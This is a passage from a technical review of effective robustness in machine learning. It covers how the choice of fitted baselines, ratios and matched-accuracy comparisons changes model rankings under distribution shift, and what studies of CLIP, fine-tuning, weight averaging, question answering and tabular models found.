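Almost any upward-sloping baseline ranks A above B, so the choice of baseline models hardly matters for that pair, but it determines how C and D rank. Anyone who publishes a ranking could compute w* for the pairs that matter and compare it with the slopes that other reasonable sets of baseline models give.

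Two models with equal ID accuracy keep their order under every baseline, straight or curved, because β predicts the same OOD accuracy for both. The difference between their scores is the difference between their OOD accuracies. The plain ResNet-50 and the one trained with DeepAugment and AugMix have nearly equal ID accuracy, so no sensible baseline would much reduce the second model's lead of 10.7 points on ImageNet-R.

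The intercept b does matter slightly once researchers convert the scores to percentage points, because the same distance on the logit scale corresponds to more points near 50% accuracy than near 100%. With w = 0.85, for example, C's residual on the logit scale is 0.016 higher than D's for any b. If b = −0.5, both models are above the line and C also leads in points, +4.5 to +3.7. If b = 0, both are below the line and C trails, −7.3 to −6.5. This reversal required a near tie and a very large shift of the line. Changing b by 0.05 would change the gap between C and D by less than 0.2 points.

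### A narrow range of accuracies

The standard error of a least-squares slope is s/√S, where s is the typical scatter of the baseline models around the line and S is the sum of the squared distances between their X values and the mean X. If the baseline models have similar accuracies, S is small and the slope is uncertain.

With 21 baseline models evenly spaced on the logit scale and a scatter of 0.05, or about one percentage point, the standard error of the slope is about 0.03 if their ID accuracies run from 60% to 85%, but about 0.14 if they run from 78% to 82%. With the narrower range, the same underlying trend could easily produce a slope of 0.7 in one sample of models and 1.0 in another, which are the two slopes that reversed the ranking of C and D.

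We can also estimate the uncertainty of a published slope from R² and the number of models K. The standard error, as a fraction of the slope, is √((1/R² − 1)/(K − 2)). For the 78 standard models of Taori and colleagues, this is less than 1% on ImageNet-V2, 2.6% on ObjectNet and about 5% on the larger set of video frames. These figures are somewhat too low because they treat the models as independent. Even so, with that many models, random scatter is a small problem on ImageNet-V2, and having the right models in the set matters more.

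The models at the ends of the range have the most influence on the slope. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) sets out the algebra for a related problem, predicting the results of large training runs from small ones. If one baseline model's Y changes by ε, the prediction at a point X₀ changes by

ε · [1/K + (X_j − X̄)(X₀ − X̄)/S],

where X_j is that model's position and X̄ is the mean. A model in the middle of the range moves the whole line by ε/K and leaves the slope alone. A model at either end tilts it, and the effect on the prediction grows with the distance between X₀ and the middle.

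### Weak models made from less data

Adding models trained on part of the training set is an easy way to widen the baseline's accuracy range, and these models stay on the line under shifts other than CIFAR-10.2 too. Taori and colleagues trained some networks on between half and one thirty-second of ImageNet, and others on only 500, 250 or 125 of its classes. They found that both changes lowered accuracy without affecting effective robustness on ImageNet-V2. Miller and colleagues got the same result on YCB-Objects, a dataset of household objects, where models trained on more data moved up the same line (R² = 0.98). *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) lists this as a known property of such shifts.

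The evidence has limits, some of which Taori and colleagues point out. They drew their subsets at random and never trained on more than the standard ImageNet set, so the experiment doesn't test the effect of adding different kinds of images. They also suggest that extra data might improve robustness only once accuracy on the original test set is nearly saturated, which could not be predicted from a line fitted to weak models.

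Very weak models sometimes behave differently too. Shi and colleagues fitted separate lines to models trained on ImageNet and on captioned photographs from YFCC. With ImageNet accuracy on the horizontal axis, the YFCC line was higher except at extremely low accuracies. *Caption supervision enables robust learners* (2022) plotted nearly 1,000 models and found that those trained on captions were often more robust than ordinary classifiers. At low accuracy, however, some ResNet-50s trained with numbers in place of captions matched or beat them.

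A few such models can change the baseline's slope. Suppose the 21 models between 60% and 85% lie exactly on a line, and we add five models with 20% ID accuracy that are 0.2 above it on the logit scale. This gap is only about two percentage points of OOD accuracy, but adding the five models lowers the slope by about 0.07. If the slope had been 0.88, C and D would change places in the ranking.

Including weak models also makes the choice of scale more important. Andreassen and colleagues note that rescaling accuracies improves the fit most when the collection includes both very high and very low performers. The fitted slope is uncertain on any scale when the range of accuracies is narrow, and widening the range makes it more precise but also more dependent on using the right scale.

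### Mixing different kinds of model

Taori and colleagues warn that on some shifts the baseline may depend on factors besides ID accuracy, such as a model's architecture. If it does, a line fitted to a mix of architectures can have a different slope from the line for any one of them.

For example, suppose two families of networks lie on parallel lines with a slope of 0.75 on the logit scale. The newer family averages 80% ID accuracy and the older one 70%, and the newer family's line is 0.1 higher, or about two points of OOD accuracy. Within each family, ID accuracy has a standard deviation of 0.2 on the logit scale. If we fit one line to equal numbers of models from both families, its slope is about 0.87. The pooled line is steeper because the family with the higher line also has higher ID accuracy. D ranks above C when we measure both against either family's own line, but below C when we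 use the pooled line.

Models trained on different datasets may not fall along a line. *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) found no obvious linear trend on the logit scale when it combined models trained on many different datasets, and concluded that a well-chosen baseline is important. One can still fit a least-squares line to such a collection and subtract its predictions, but the result no longer compares a model with any recognisable kind of ordinary model.

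Shi and colleagues' results show that a model's score can depend heavily on the other models used to fit the baseline. They fitted one baseline to ImageNet classifiers and models trained on YFCC, and another to ImageNet classifiers and models trained on LAION. Both used ImageNet accuracy as the only predictor. On ImageNet-R, the ImageNet classifiers had an average ρ of −2.8 points against the first baseline and −9.5 against the second. One set had 36 ImageNet classifiers and the other had 37, so the change in the other models probably explains most of the difference, although the sets of shared classes may also have differed. The LAION models did far better on ImageNet-R and raised the fitted line. That line fitted the data poorly, with an R² of 0.216, which is a good reason to distrust any score measured from it.

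The choice of baseline models affects the ranking partly because least squares makes their residuals average zero on the scale of the fit, so any group in the baseline pulls the line toward itself. A new training method will therefore look less unusual if the baseline includes models trained with it. Taori and colleagues avoid this by leaving out models with robustness techniques or extra data. Shi and colleagues include every type of training data so that the baseline does not favour one.

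Other researchers choose baseline models to suit the question. *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (2024) uses baseline models trained from scratch on the reference dataset, so the score measures what pre-training adds. The set of baseline models changes from one experiment to the next. *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* (2022) uses language models that were fully fine-tuned, meaning that all their weights were adjusted on the question-answering data. By construction, these models have about zero effective robustness on aggregate. A score of +3 would therefore mean different things in the two studies.

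Reusing an existing baseline avoids some of this. *Interpreting CLIP* took the accuracies that Taori and colleagues had collected and fitted a line to the average over several ImageNet shifts. Studies that share a baseline can compare their scores directly. But a baseline from 2020 contains no newer standard models, so more and more of the models under study will outperform every model in it.

### Beyond the best baseline model

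For a model with higher ID accuracy than every baseline model, β(x) is an extrapolation. The two baselines in the example with C and D differ by at most 2.5 points between 70% and 80% ID accuracy, but at 90% they predict 84.5% and 79.2%. A model with 90% ID accuracy and 82% OOD accuracy would have a ρ of −2.5 under the first baseline and +2.8 under the second. If all the baseline models had ID accuracies between 70% and 80%, scatter of a point or two could make it hard to tell which line was right.

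Random error also grows outside the range. For the 21 models with ID accuracy between 78% and 82%, the standard error of the predicted OOD accuracy is about 0.2 points in the middle of that range and about 1.7 points at 90%. This calculation assumes that the straight line continues. If it bends outside the range, the error can be larger, and we can't detect the bend from the baseline data.

The models that researchers most want to score are often in this position, because they combine an unusual training method with high accuracy. On ImageNet-V2, Taori and colleagues give EfficientNet-L2 (NoisyStudent), which was trained on 300 million extra images, a ρ of +1.1 points, because it lost 7.5 points of accuracy where the baseline predicted a loss of 8.6. On Andreassen and colleagues' curve, that predicted loss corresponds to about 88% ImageNet accuracy, compared with about 85% for most of the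 best models in the collection. The score is probably sound because the baseline fits well and is extrapolated only a little, but a slope 0.07 lower would roughly double it.

### One study, three sets of baseline models

Ponnock (2026), in *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?*, scored the same networks against three sets of baseline models. The networks were small vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and compute how much each patch should draw on the others. Ponnock trained them on 100 ImageNet classes in three ways:

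- from scratch, starting with random weights
- by fine-tuning, starting with the weights of a pretrained teacher network
- by attention transfer, starting with random weights and learning to copy the teacher's attention maps, the record of which patches draw on which

Each method had three runs with different random seeds. A stopping rule ended most runs when their ID accuracy seemed to have levelled off. The three attention-transfer runs ended after 145, 220 and 290 passes through the data. Another twelve runs added a penalty that made the attention maps more varied. Three reruns without the stopping rule brought the total to 24 models, with ID accuracies from 82.5% to 89.3%.

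Ponnock's main score is OOD accuracy divided by ID accuracy, averaged over ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-V2. An appendix instead uses the average residual from lines fitted on the probit scale. The table gives the fine-tuned model's score minus the attention-transfer model's for each seed. The last column is the correlation between score and stopping time over the 15 attention-transfer runs, with and without the penalty.

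| Score and baseline models | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Correlation with stopping time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio, no baseline | +0.0575 | +0.0323 | +0.0181 | +0.978 |
| Residual, all 24 models | −0.0181 | −0.0122 | +0.0525 | −0.562 |
| Residual, fine-tuned and from scratch | −0.0841 | −0.0464 | +0.0421 | −0.854 |
| Residual, those plus attention transfer without the penalty | −0.0335 | −0.0255 | +0.0515 | −0.689 |

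Changing the baseline models did not change the sign of any gap, but it changed the size of one by more than a factor of four. Gaps shifted more when the paired models differed more in ID accuracy, as the slope formula predicts. Between the baseline with all 24 models and the one with only fine-tuned and from-scratch models, the gaps shifted by 0.066, 0.034 and 0.010, for pairs whose ID accuracies differed by 6.7, 2.9 and 1.2 points. A baseline about 0.2 steeper would produce shifts of roughly these sizes, and it would hardly affect seed 2, whose two models had nearly equal ID accuracy.

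The steepness probably comes from mixing two kinds of model. The baseline with only fine-tuned and from-scratch models is fitted to six networks in two tight clusters, one around 85% ID accuracy and one around 89%. On ImageNet-V2, a line through the averages of the two clusters has a slope of about 1.2 on the logit scale, well above Andreassen and colleagues' 0.92 for all 1,000 classes. The models in the more accurate cluster were pretrained, so the slope includes any robustness they gained from pretraining.

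The correlation was weakest when the baseline was fitted to all 24 models, and this is also partly a result of the fitting method. Least squares makes the residuals of the fitted models uncorrelated with their ID accuracy. Eighteen of the 24 were attention-transfer models, and runs that stopped later were also more accurate, so the fitted baseline absorbs much of the trend.

Ponnock treats the appendix as a sensitivity check, not a replacement for the main results. The appendix analysis was not preregistered, and Ponnock computed it at the final review. The range of accuracies is also too narrow to determine a baseline like Taori and colleagues'. On the logit scale, it is less than half as wide as the range from 60% to 85%. The negative correlation appeared with every usable baseline Ponnock tried, but those baselines share many models, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent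 fits would be.

### Why ratios and residuals disagree

The bigger disagreement in the table is between the ratio and the residuals. Attention-transfer models became more robust with longer training according to the ratio, but less robust according to the residuals. Both scores correctly describe the same accuracies. The later models were more accurate on shifted images, but by less than the fitted lines predicted from their gains in ID accuracy.

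A ratio has an implicit baseline of its own. All models with the same ratio c lie on the line y = cx, where x is ID accuracy and y is OOD accuracy, so ranking by the ratio amounts to asking which of these lines a model is on. On the logit scale, the slope of such a line at any point is

(1 − x)/(1 − y).

This slope is less than 1 whenever OOD accuracy is lower than ID accuracy, and it approaches zero as ID accuracy approaches 100%. The best models in Ponnock's study had about 88% ID accuracy and an average ratio of 0.49, which corresponds to a slope of about 0.2. Fitted baselines are usually much steeper. The ratio therefore favours models with high ID accuracy, and it ranks any pair differently from the residual if the pair's w* lies between the two slopes. C and D are such a pair under the steeper baseline. The ratio puts D first, with 0.875 against 0.857 for C.

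Ponnock's seed 0 network is a real example. When the stopping rule ended its training early, it had 82.5% ID accuracy and 70.0% accuracy on ImageNet-V2. After the full training schedule, it had 88.5% and 79.2%. Longer training increased robustness as measured by the ratio. Because w* for these two versions is about 1.0, it decreased robustness relative to the line through the fine-tuned and from-scratch clusters, which has a slope of 1.2. A slope of 0.92 would give a small increase, but that value was fitted on 1,000 classes and may not apply to 100. Whether longer training raised or lowered effective robustness on this test set therefore depends on a slope that can't be estimated well from the study's own models.

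Both scores are called effective robustness, which makes the difference between them easy to miss. Ponnock says openly that the definitions conflict. In other studies, readers need to know whether a score is a ratio or a distance from a fitted line before they compare it with another score.

### Comparing models at the same ID accuracy

If two models have the same ID accuracy, the slope doesn't affect their comparison, and the ratio and the residual rank them the same way. Researchers can match ID accuracy by saving a network's weights regularly during training and comparing versions with equal accuracy. Ponnock saved weights every five passes through the data, then paired fine-tuned and attention-transfer versions of the same seed, aiming for ID accuracies within half a point of a common target.

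At the highest accuracies that both methods reached, about 88%, the gaps in the ratio were +0.0037, −0.0030 and +0.0049. Between the models at the point where the stopping rule ended training, the gaps were +0.0575, +0.0323 and +0.0181. Most of fine-tuning's apparent advantage came from comparing finished models with unfinished ones. Matching the models by accuracy gives a clearer result here than any of the three baselines, because it doesn't require a slope.

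The method has its own costs:

- **Noise.** A comparison of two models lacks the averaging that a fitted line provides. At about 82.5% ID accuracy, the three attention-transfer seeds had ratios from 0.437 to 0.480, a range nearly as large as the biggest gap Ponnock was trying to explain. Ponnock puts the measurement noise for a single pair at half a point to one point.
- **Imperfect matches.** One fine-tuned version missed its target by 0.54 points of ID accuracy. By Ponnock's estimate, this alone exaggerated the gap by about 0.6 points.
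- **Different stages of training.** Two versions can have equal accuracy when one is halfway through its schedule and the other has finished. Ponnock found such a pair among the fine-tuned models, with ID accuracies of 87.10% and 87.18%, and the unfinished one had a ratio 2 points higher. The comparison then mixes the effect of the method with the effect of stopping early.
- **Expense.** The highest matches required rerunning the attention-transfer models to the end of their schedules. Ponnock estimates that the full set of measurements cost several hundred dollars for these small networks, and would cost roughly a hundred times as much at the scale of earlier work on attention transfer.

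A matched comparison is also valid only at the matched accuracy. At the lower matched levels, Ponnock's gaps were +0.0237, −0.0145 and +0.0049, so fine-tuning would have seemed clearly better with one seed and worse with another. Repeating the comparison at several accuracies helps, but each accuracy needs new pairs.

Most published models come as a single set of weights, so researchers can't choose a version whose accuracy matches another model's. They could train a weaker version on less data, provided that this keeps the model on its line. Researchers without the training data or budget for that can either find two published models with matching accuracy or rely on a fitted baseline.

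## What the score has found about training methods and data

Most findings about effective robustness come from studies of image classifiers, done between 2020 and 2023, that used ImageNet as the only reference test set. In those studies, training data mattered far more than training technique, and models lost effective robustness when fine-tuned on ImageNet. Later work on question answering found a similar pattern.

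### The 204-model comparison

Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions, which took about a billion predictions. They count 78 standard models, used to fit the baseline, 86 models with a robustness technique, and 30 trained on much more data. These counts add up to 194, ten short of the total. The robustness techniques include adversarial training, altered training images and changes to the network's design.

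Few of these techniques helped on photographs collected in a new way. Among models more accurate than ResNet-50, the main ones above the ImageNet-V2 baseline were trained on much more data than the standard ImageNet set, and even their effective robustness was small.

| Model | Extra training data | ρ on ImageNet-V2 |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | ImageNet images in 11,000 classes | +2.1 points |
| ResNeXt (several versions) | 1 billion Instagram images | +1.5 points |
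| EfficientNet-L2 (NoisyStudent) | JFT-300M, 300 million images held by Google | +1.1 points |
| ResNet-101 | JFT-300M | −0.23 points |

The model trained on the Instagram collection, which is nearly 800 times the size of ImageNet's training set, gains a point and a half. GoogLeNet, an ordinary network without extra data, scores +1.0 on the same shift, so NoisyStudent's +1.1 is weak evidence of unusual robustness. The two JFT models also show that a large dataset doesn't guarantee a positive score. They differ in both architecture and training method, since NoisyStudent learns partly from labels that an earlier model assigned, so we can't tell from the comparison which difference matters.

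In the same study, Taori and colleagues examined whether robustness to synthetic changes predicts robustness to natural ones. For each non-standard model, they compared effective robustness on four natural shifts with robustness to image corruptions and to adversarial attacks. The table gives the correlations and the R² of each baseline.

| Shift from ImageNet | R² of baseline | Correlation with corruption robustness | Correlation with adversarial robustness |
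|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 1.00 | 0.24 | −0.05 |
| ObjectNet | 0.95 | −0.01 | −0.26 |
| Video frames, smaller set | 0.95 | 0.61 | 0.30 |
| Video frames, larger set | 0.83 | 0.52 | 0.36 |

A model's performance on corrupted images barely predicts its performance on ImageNet-V2 or ObjectNet. The correlations are higher on video frames, perhaps because compression and motion blur degrade frames in ways that resemble the synthetic corruptions. Some training techniques also helped on video frames. On the larger video set, a ResNet-50 trained on JPEG-compressed images had a ρ of +5.4 points and a τ of +6.3, and one trained on images with Gaussian noise had +3.6 and +4.0. Sampling error on that set is about two points either way, but its baseline fits worst of all the shifts, and the gains did not carry over to the others.

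Adversarial training helped most on the two test sets that score a model on the worst of several neighbouring video frames. Its average ρ there was +6.7 and +4.9 points, though its average τ was negative. The ρ and τ averages cover different models, because Taori and colleagues computed τ only for versions of ResNet-50, which had a lower average ρ of +4.3 and +3.9. NoisyStudent was the only model trained on extra data that combined high accuracy with a substantial ρ on these tests (+2.4 and +7.4).

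ImageNet-R is a bigger exception. On its paintings, toys and other renditions, the best model trained with extra data had a ρ of +29.1 points, and DeepAugment combined with AugMix reached +11.2. An adversarially trained network with an added component that filters noise from its internal features had a ρ of +22.7 and a τ of +5.7. Hendrycks and colleagues' adversarially trained ResNet-50 lost 4.7 points on the same images, so adversarial training does not help every network. The evidence that robustness techniques fail on natural shifts is therefore much stronger for new photographs than for renditions.

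### Zero-shot CLIP

In 2021, Radford and colleagues reported far larger gains. They averaged accuracy over seven natural shifts (the two sets of video frames, ObjectNet, ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch) and found that every zero-shot CLIP model was well above the line for ImageNet models. The gap between accuracy on ImageNet and on the shifted sets was up to 75% smaller. They also compared the best CLIP model with a ResNet-101 of the same ImageNet accuracy, so the slope of the baseline does not affect that result.

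Part of CLIP's advantage comes from letting users choose the class names. The two video datasets use broad categories such as "person", which ImageNet doesn't have. With an ordinary ImageNet classifier, researchers have to count predictions of "baseball player", "bridegroom" and "scuba diver" as "person". With CLIP, they can enter "person" as a class name. Using each dataset's own class names instead of one fixed set of ImageNet classes raised CLIP's average effective robustness by 5 points, mostly through large gains on a few datasets.

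Radford and colleagues suggested that zero-shot models are robust because they aren't trained on ImageNet and so can't learn patterns that hold only there. They tested this by fitting a classifier to CLIP's features with 1, 2, 4 and up to 128 labelled ImageNet images per class, then with the whole training set. Effective robustness shrank as they used more labels, and almost disappeared with the whole training set. With 16 images per class, the classifier matched zero-shot CLIP on ImageNet but did worse on the shifted sets.

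The fully fitted classifier's average accuracy under shift barely changed, but its accuracy on individual shifts did. It rose noticeably on ImageNet-V2, whose makers had copied ImageNet's procedure, and fell by 1.9 points on ImageNet-A, 2.8 on ImageNet Sketch, 3.8 on ObjectNet and 4.7 on ImageNet-R. These results fit the explanation, since the labels helped most on the test set most like ImageNet. But as Radford and colleagues acknowledge, CLIP also differs from ordinary classifiers in its huge and varied training set and in its use of text, and either might have produced the robustness.

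*Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* found that CLIP generally did no better than the corresponding standard models on tests other than natural distribution shifts.

### Training data or language

In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues tried to separate five possible causes: the size of the training set, the kind of images in it, the use of text in training, the use of text prompts at test time, and the contrastive loss, the training objective that pulls matching images and texts together.

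The team needed images with both captions and class labels to isolate the effect of text. Many ImageNet photographs came from Flickr, so the team used the 14.2 million image addresses in an old release of ImageNet to recover the original title, description and tags of 463,622 training images. They call the result ImageNet-Captions. The class name appears in the text for 94% of the images, so the captions are usable for training.

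They then trained a CLIP model on the images and captions, and an ordinary classifier with the same image encoder on the same images and their labels. The two kinds of model followed roughly the same line on most of the natural shifts, and neither came close to the robustness of the original CLIP. They also tried starting from the original CLIP's text encoder, which had already learned from 400 million pairs. This raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

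These CLIP models reached at most 31.5% ImageNet accuracy when they trained on the original captions alone. In its next experiment, the team found clear effective robustness in models that were only slightly more accurate, which makes it less likely that the CLIP models were too weak to show robustness, whatever its cause.

For that experiment, Fang and colleagues removed nearly all the language from the training process and kept the images. They used the 15-million-image subset of YFCC100M:

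1. They started from a network that had learned from the images alone with SimCLR, a method that trains a network to give similar outputs for two altered copies of the same picture.
2. They searched each title and description for the name of an ImageNet class, and kept the images that matched exactly one. This left 1.7 million images, 11.4% of the total.
3. They fine-tuned the network as an ordinary classifier on those images, with the matched names as labels.

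A model with no text encoder, trained on images with labels derived from their captions, had 35.7% accuracy on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted sets. A CLIP model trained on all the images and captions had 37.9% and 19.9%. Their effective robustness was similar, and both were above the baseline fitted to ImageNet models.

Prompts and the loss function were easier to rule out as explanations for CLIP's effective robustness. In more than a hundred trials with different templates, class names and synonyms, some prompts raised effective robustness, but only by lowering accuracy. Random guessing has the same effect. For example, on Andreassen and colleagues' ImageNet-V2 curve, an ordinary model with 76% ID accuracy has 64% OOD accuracy. If it guessed at random on half the images, it would score about 38% ID and 32% OOD. The curve predicts 28% OOD accuracy for a model with 38% ID accuracy,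 so ρ would rise from zero to about +4 even though the model's accuracy had halved. As for the loss, several contrastive methods trained on ImageNet images showed little or no effective robustness.

Fang and colleagues conclude that the kind of images in the training set explains nearly all of CLIP's robustness. Text helps indirectly, because it lets developers gather varied images without paying for consistent labels. *Interpreting CLIP* supports this conclusion with a wider set of models. For each architecture, zero-shot models trained on any of six web collections were robust, while those trained on ImageNet-Captions were not.

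The evidence against text as the direct cause is strong, but it is less clear what makes one set of images better than another. Fang and colleagues call YFCC more diverse than ImageNet, but their experiments swap whole datasets, which differ in many ways at once. The baseline also used ImageNet accuracy as its only predictor, and the advantage of models trained on other data shrank when Shi and colleagues added a second reference test set.

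### Mixing sources and adding data

*Quality Not Quantity* (2022) found that CLIP models trained on a mixture of two web collections, YFCC and LAION, were less robust than models trained on the better one alone, so diversity isn't all that matters. Each training set had 15 million image-text pairs, and the mixture drew 7.5 million from each source. Models trained on the mixture fell on a line between the lines for YFCC alone and LAION alone. Changing the proportions moved the line smoothly from one to the other.

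Training on all 30 million pairs gave nearly the same line as training on the half-and-half mixture of 15 million, so doubling the data made little difference to robustness at a given ImageNet accuracy. The mixture averaged the strengths of its sources instead of adding them. A developer who cares about one particular shift would do better to use the source that works best for it than to pool everything available. But the best source may vary from shift to shift, in which case a mixture offers a compromise.

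The amount of data seems to matter more when developers pre-train a model on one dataset and fine-tune it on another. Andreassen and colleagues pre-trained networks on random fractions of JFT, then fine-tuned them on CIFAR-10. The highest effective robustness a network reached during fine-tuning rose with the amount of JFT data, then levelled off. They suspect this happened because every network had the same number of training steps, too few to benefit from the largest sets.

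Ramanujan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness*, also found that the quantity of pre-training data mattered most for the robustness of fine-tuned models. They tested mainly on iWildCam, a collection of wildlife photographs from automatic cameras, in which the shifted test images come from cameras in new places.

These findings are compatible with the earlier result that training on a fraction of ImageNet leaves effective robustness unchanged. Fang and colleagues used that result to rule out training-set size as a cause of CLIP's robustness. That argument is weak on its own, because the experiment varied the amount of data from the reference distribution, and CLIP's images came from elsewhere. The test with 15 and 30 million web pairs is more relevant, and it points to the same conclusion for zero-shot models.

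### How fine-tuning removes the advantage

Fine-tuning usually makes a model more accurate. Andreassen and colleagues measured how it changes effective robustness by testing models after every pass through the fine-tuning data. Most of their models were Big Transfer (BiT) networks, a family of ResNets that Google pre-trained on ImageNet, on a larger version of ImageNet, or on JFT.

As pre-trained networks were fine-tuned, their effective robustness generally rose to a peak and then declined. On CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNet-V2, it had disappeared by the end of training. This rise and fall occurred across architectures, learning rates and loss functions, whether the researchers fine-tuned the whole network or only its last layer. Larger networks and larger pre-training sets produced higher peaks. Networks trained from random weights showed little effective robustness at any stage.

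OOD accuracy kept rising during fine-tuning, even as effective robustness (ρ) fell. For example, a model might have 70% accuracy on ImageNet and 62% on ImageNet-V2 halfway through fine-tuning, then 85% and 75.2% at the end. The fitted baseline predicts ImageNet-V2 accuracy of 57.2% at the halfway point and 75.2% at the end, so ρ falls from +4.8 points to zero. The finished model is still the better choice for classifying the shifted images, because it gets 13 points more of them right.

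How much effective robustness a model keeps after fine-tuning depends on the shift. The same fine-tuned BiT network had none left on ImageNet-V2 but kept some on ImageNet-R and ObjectNet. *Interpreting CLIP* likewise found that fine-tuned CLIP models were less robust than the zero-shot versions but significantly more robust than ordinary classifiers across five natural shifts.

Andreassen and colleagues also tested a BiT network without fine-tuning it on ImageNet, by matching JFT's class names to ImageNet's. Its ImageNet accuracy was about 5 points below CLIP's, but its effective robustness was the same. They take this as a sign that zero-shot use explains much of CLIP's score. The result also fits the view that the training images are responsible, because this network learned from JFT and, like Fang and colleagues' YFCC classifier, had no text encoder. The two explanations are hard to separate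 because zero-shot models are, almost by definition, trained on something other than the reference dataset.

#### What the robust models get right

At their peak, the pre-trained networks made different mistakes from standard models. Of the images that every standard model got wrong, the best BiT network classified 237 correctly, or about 10%, and zero-shot CLIP about 8%. The researchers looked through the 237 images, which came from 198 classes, and found no pattern.

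After full fine-tuning, the BiT network's mistakes resembled those of ordinary models again. CLIP's mistakes remained somewhat unusual even after its effective robustness fell to nearly zero. So unusual predictions may be necessary for a high score, as Mania and Sra's theory implies, but they aren't sufficient.

#### Attempts to keep it

Retaining accuracy on the pre-training dataset is apparently not enough to prevent the loss of effective robustness during fine-tuning. Andreassen and colleagues tested whether forgetting explained the loss, using a ResNet-18 pre-trained on ImageNet. By the time it reached 92% accuracy on CIFAR-10, its ImageNet accuracy had dropped from 69% to 39%. Mixing ImageNet images into the fine-tuning data kept its ImageNet accuracy at 63% but did not improve its effective robustness.

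Keeping the original ImageNet classes as the network's possible answers worked no better. Fine-tuning on only the 5,000 hardest CIFAR-10 images raised peak effective robustness, possibly because CIFAR-10.1 also contains harder images, but it lowered final accuracy. No schedule of easy and hard images gave both high accuracy and high effective robustness.

### Averaging the weights

A simpler method worked better. *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (2021) introduced WiSE-FT, which averages a network's weights from before and after fine-tuning. If θ₀ stands for the weights of the zero-shot model and θ₁ for those of the fine-tuned one, the new weights are

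θ = (1 − α)·θ₀ + α·θ₁,

where α is a number between 0 and 1. At α = 0 the result is the zero-shot model, and at α = 1 it is the fine-tuned one. The average is a single network of the same size, so it costs nothing extra to train or run.

It is not obvious why averaging weights should work, since a network's output is a complicated function of its weights and the average of two good networks is often a bad one. But when two networks are trained from the same starting point, the error sometimes stays low along the whole straight line between their weights. Earlier research had found this for two fine-tuning runs of one model. Averaging can fail if fine-tuning moves the weights too far. *Masked Images Are Counterfactual Samples for Robust Fine-tuning* (2023) raises this possibility for its own fine-tuning method, which trains on partly masked images. The paper also tries training a network to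 imitate the averaged model.

WiSE-FT improved accuracy on shifted data by 1 to 9 points over zero-shot CLIP while keeping high accuracy on the target dataset. Other zero-shot models showed similar trends. With BASIC-L, a larger model of the same kind as CLIP, WiSE-FT's averaging raised ImageNet accuracy by 0.4 points over the fine-tuned version and average accuracy under shift by 2 to 11 points. Because ID accuracy barely changed, the baseline's prediction barely changed either, so nearly all of the improvement under shift counts as both effective and relative robustness. Few techniques in the 204-model comparison improved both kinds of robustness.

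### Question answering

Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues made a similar comparison for text in *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*. They tested more than 350 language models, from 11 million to 175 billion parameters, on 16 sets of questions. The reference set was SQuAD, where each answer is a phrase in a Wikipedia passage. The other 15 drew on sources such as Amazon reviews, news stories, medical articles and school textbooks. They scored answers with F1, which gives partial credit when an answer shares words with the correct one.

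The baseline models were fully fine-tuned on SQuAD, with an extra layer that marks where the answer starts and ends. Among models adapted this way, three types of transformer architecture were about equally robust, and model size had little effect. Methods that adjust only a small share of the weights made no noticeable difference. Neither did RXF or FreeLB, two fine-tuning methods designed for robustness.

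The models clearly above the line had learned little or nothing from SQuAD. Some answered without any examples, and others used in-context learning, in which the prompt contains a few solved examples and the weights stay fixed. A third group had been fine-tuned on a small number of examples to generate the answer as text. For GPT-type models in this third group, effective robustness fell as the number of examples rose from 16 to 1,024, much as it did when CLIP was given more ImageNet labels.

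Among the best models, high effective robustness brought no advantage in absolute performance. The best fine-tuned model and the best in-context model did about equally well on the other 15 datasets, but the fine-tuned one was more than 10 points better on SQuAD, which makes it the better choice for someone who also has SQuAD-like questions to answer. The comparison of architectures is also less certain than it looks, because the models were pre-trained on different texts.

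### Language models and tables in 2026

Two studies from 2026 are related but don't compute the score. In *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues studied rewording, which is a different problem from distribution shift. They gave nine language models 100 questions from each of six datasets, each in 24 versions that differed in wording, examples, random added text or sampling settings. They counted a model as consistent on a question if it gave equivalent answers to all 24 versions.

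Ashury-Tahan and colleagues found that average performance explained 92.4% of the variation in consistency, and they infer that robustness comes mostly from mastering a task. But each point in their regression is one model on one dataset, and the datasets range from easy film reviews to graduate-level science, so the fit may mostly reflect the difference between easy and hard tasks. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, two models from the same family performed within a point of each other, yet the larger was consistent on 78% of questions and the smaller on 56%. A baseline fitted to one dataset could measure such differences.

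Spreadsheet-like data are the subject of the other study. Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*, tested nine models that read a table of labelled rows and predict the labels of new rows without further training. They used three datasets with built-in shifts:

- **Voting** predicts whether Americans voted, with the southern states held out as the shifted data.
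- **Childhood Lead** predicts high levels of lead in children's blood, with the split by household poverty.
- **HELOC** predicts whether borrowers will repay a home loan, with a different share of good borrowers in the shifted data.

The measure was ROC-AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. It fell by 0.003 to 0.060 under the shifts, with the largest drops on Childhood Lead. Loza and colleagues report that models that did better on familiar data also tended to do better on shifted data, as earlier work had found for older tabular methods. But they fitted no baseline, so a smaller drop here is ambiguous in the same way as a smaller drop on ImageNet-V2.

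On HELOC, the relationship between ID and OOD scores looks doubtful. The models' ID scores all lay between 0.70 and 0.74, and two versions of TabICL had the best OOD scores despite middling ID scores. The ID test set had just 278 rows, which gives each score a standard error of roughly 0.03. Some of that error cancels when all the models are tested on the same rows, but a line fitted to nine points in so narrow a range would still have a very uncertain slope.

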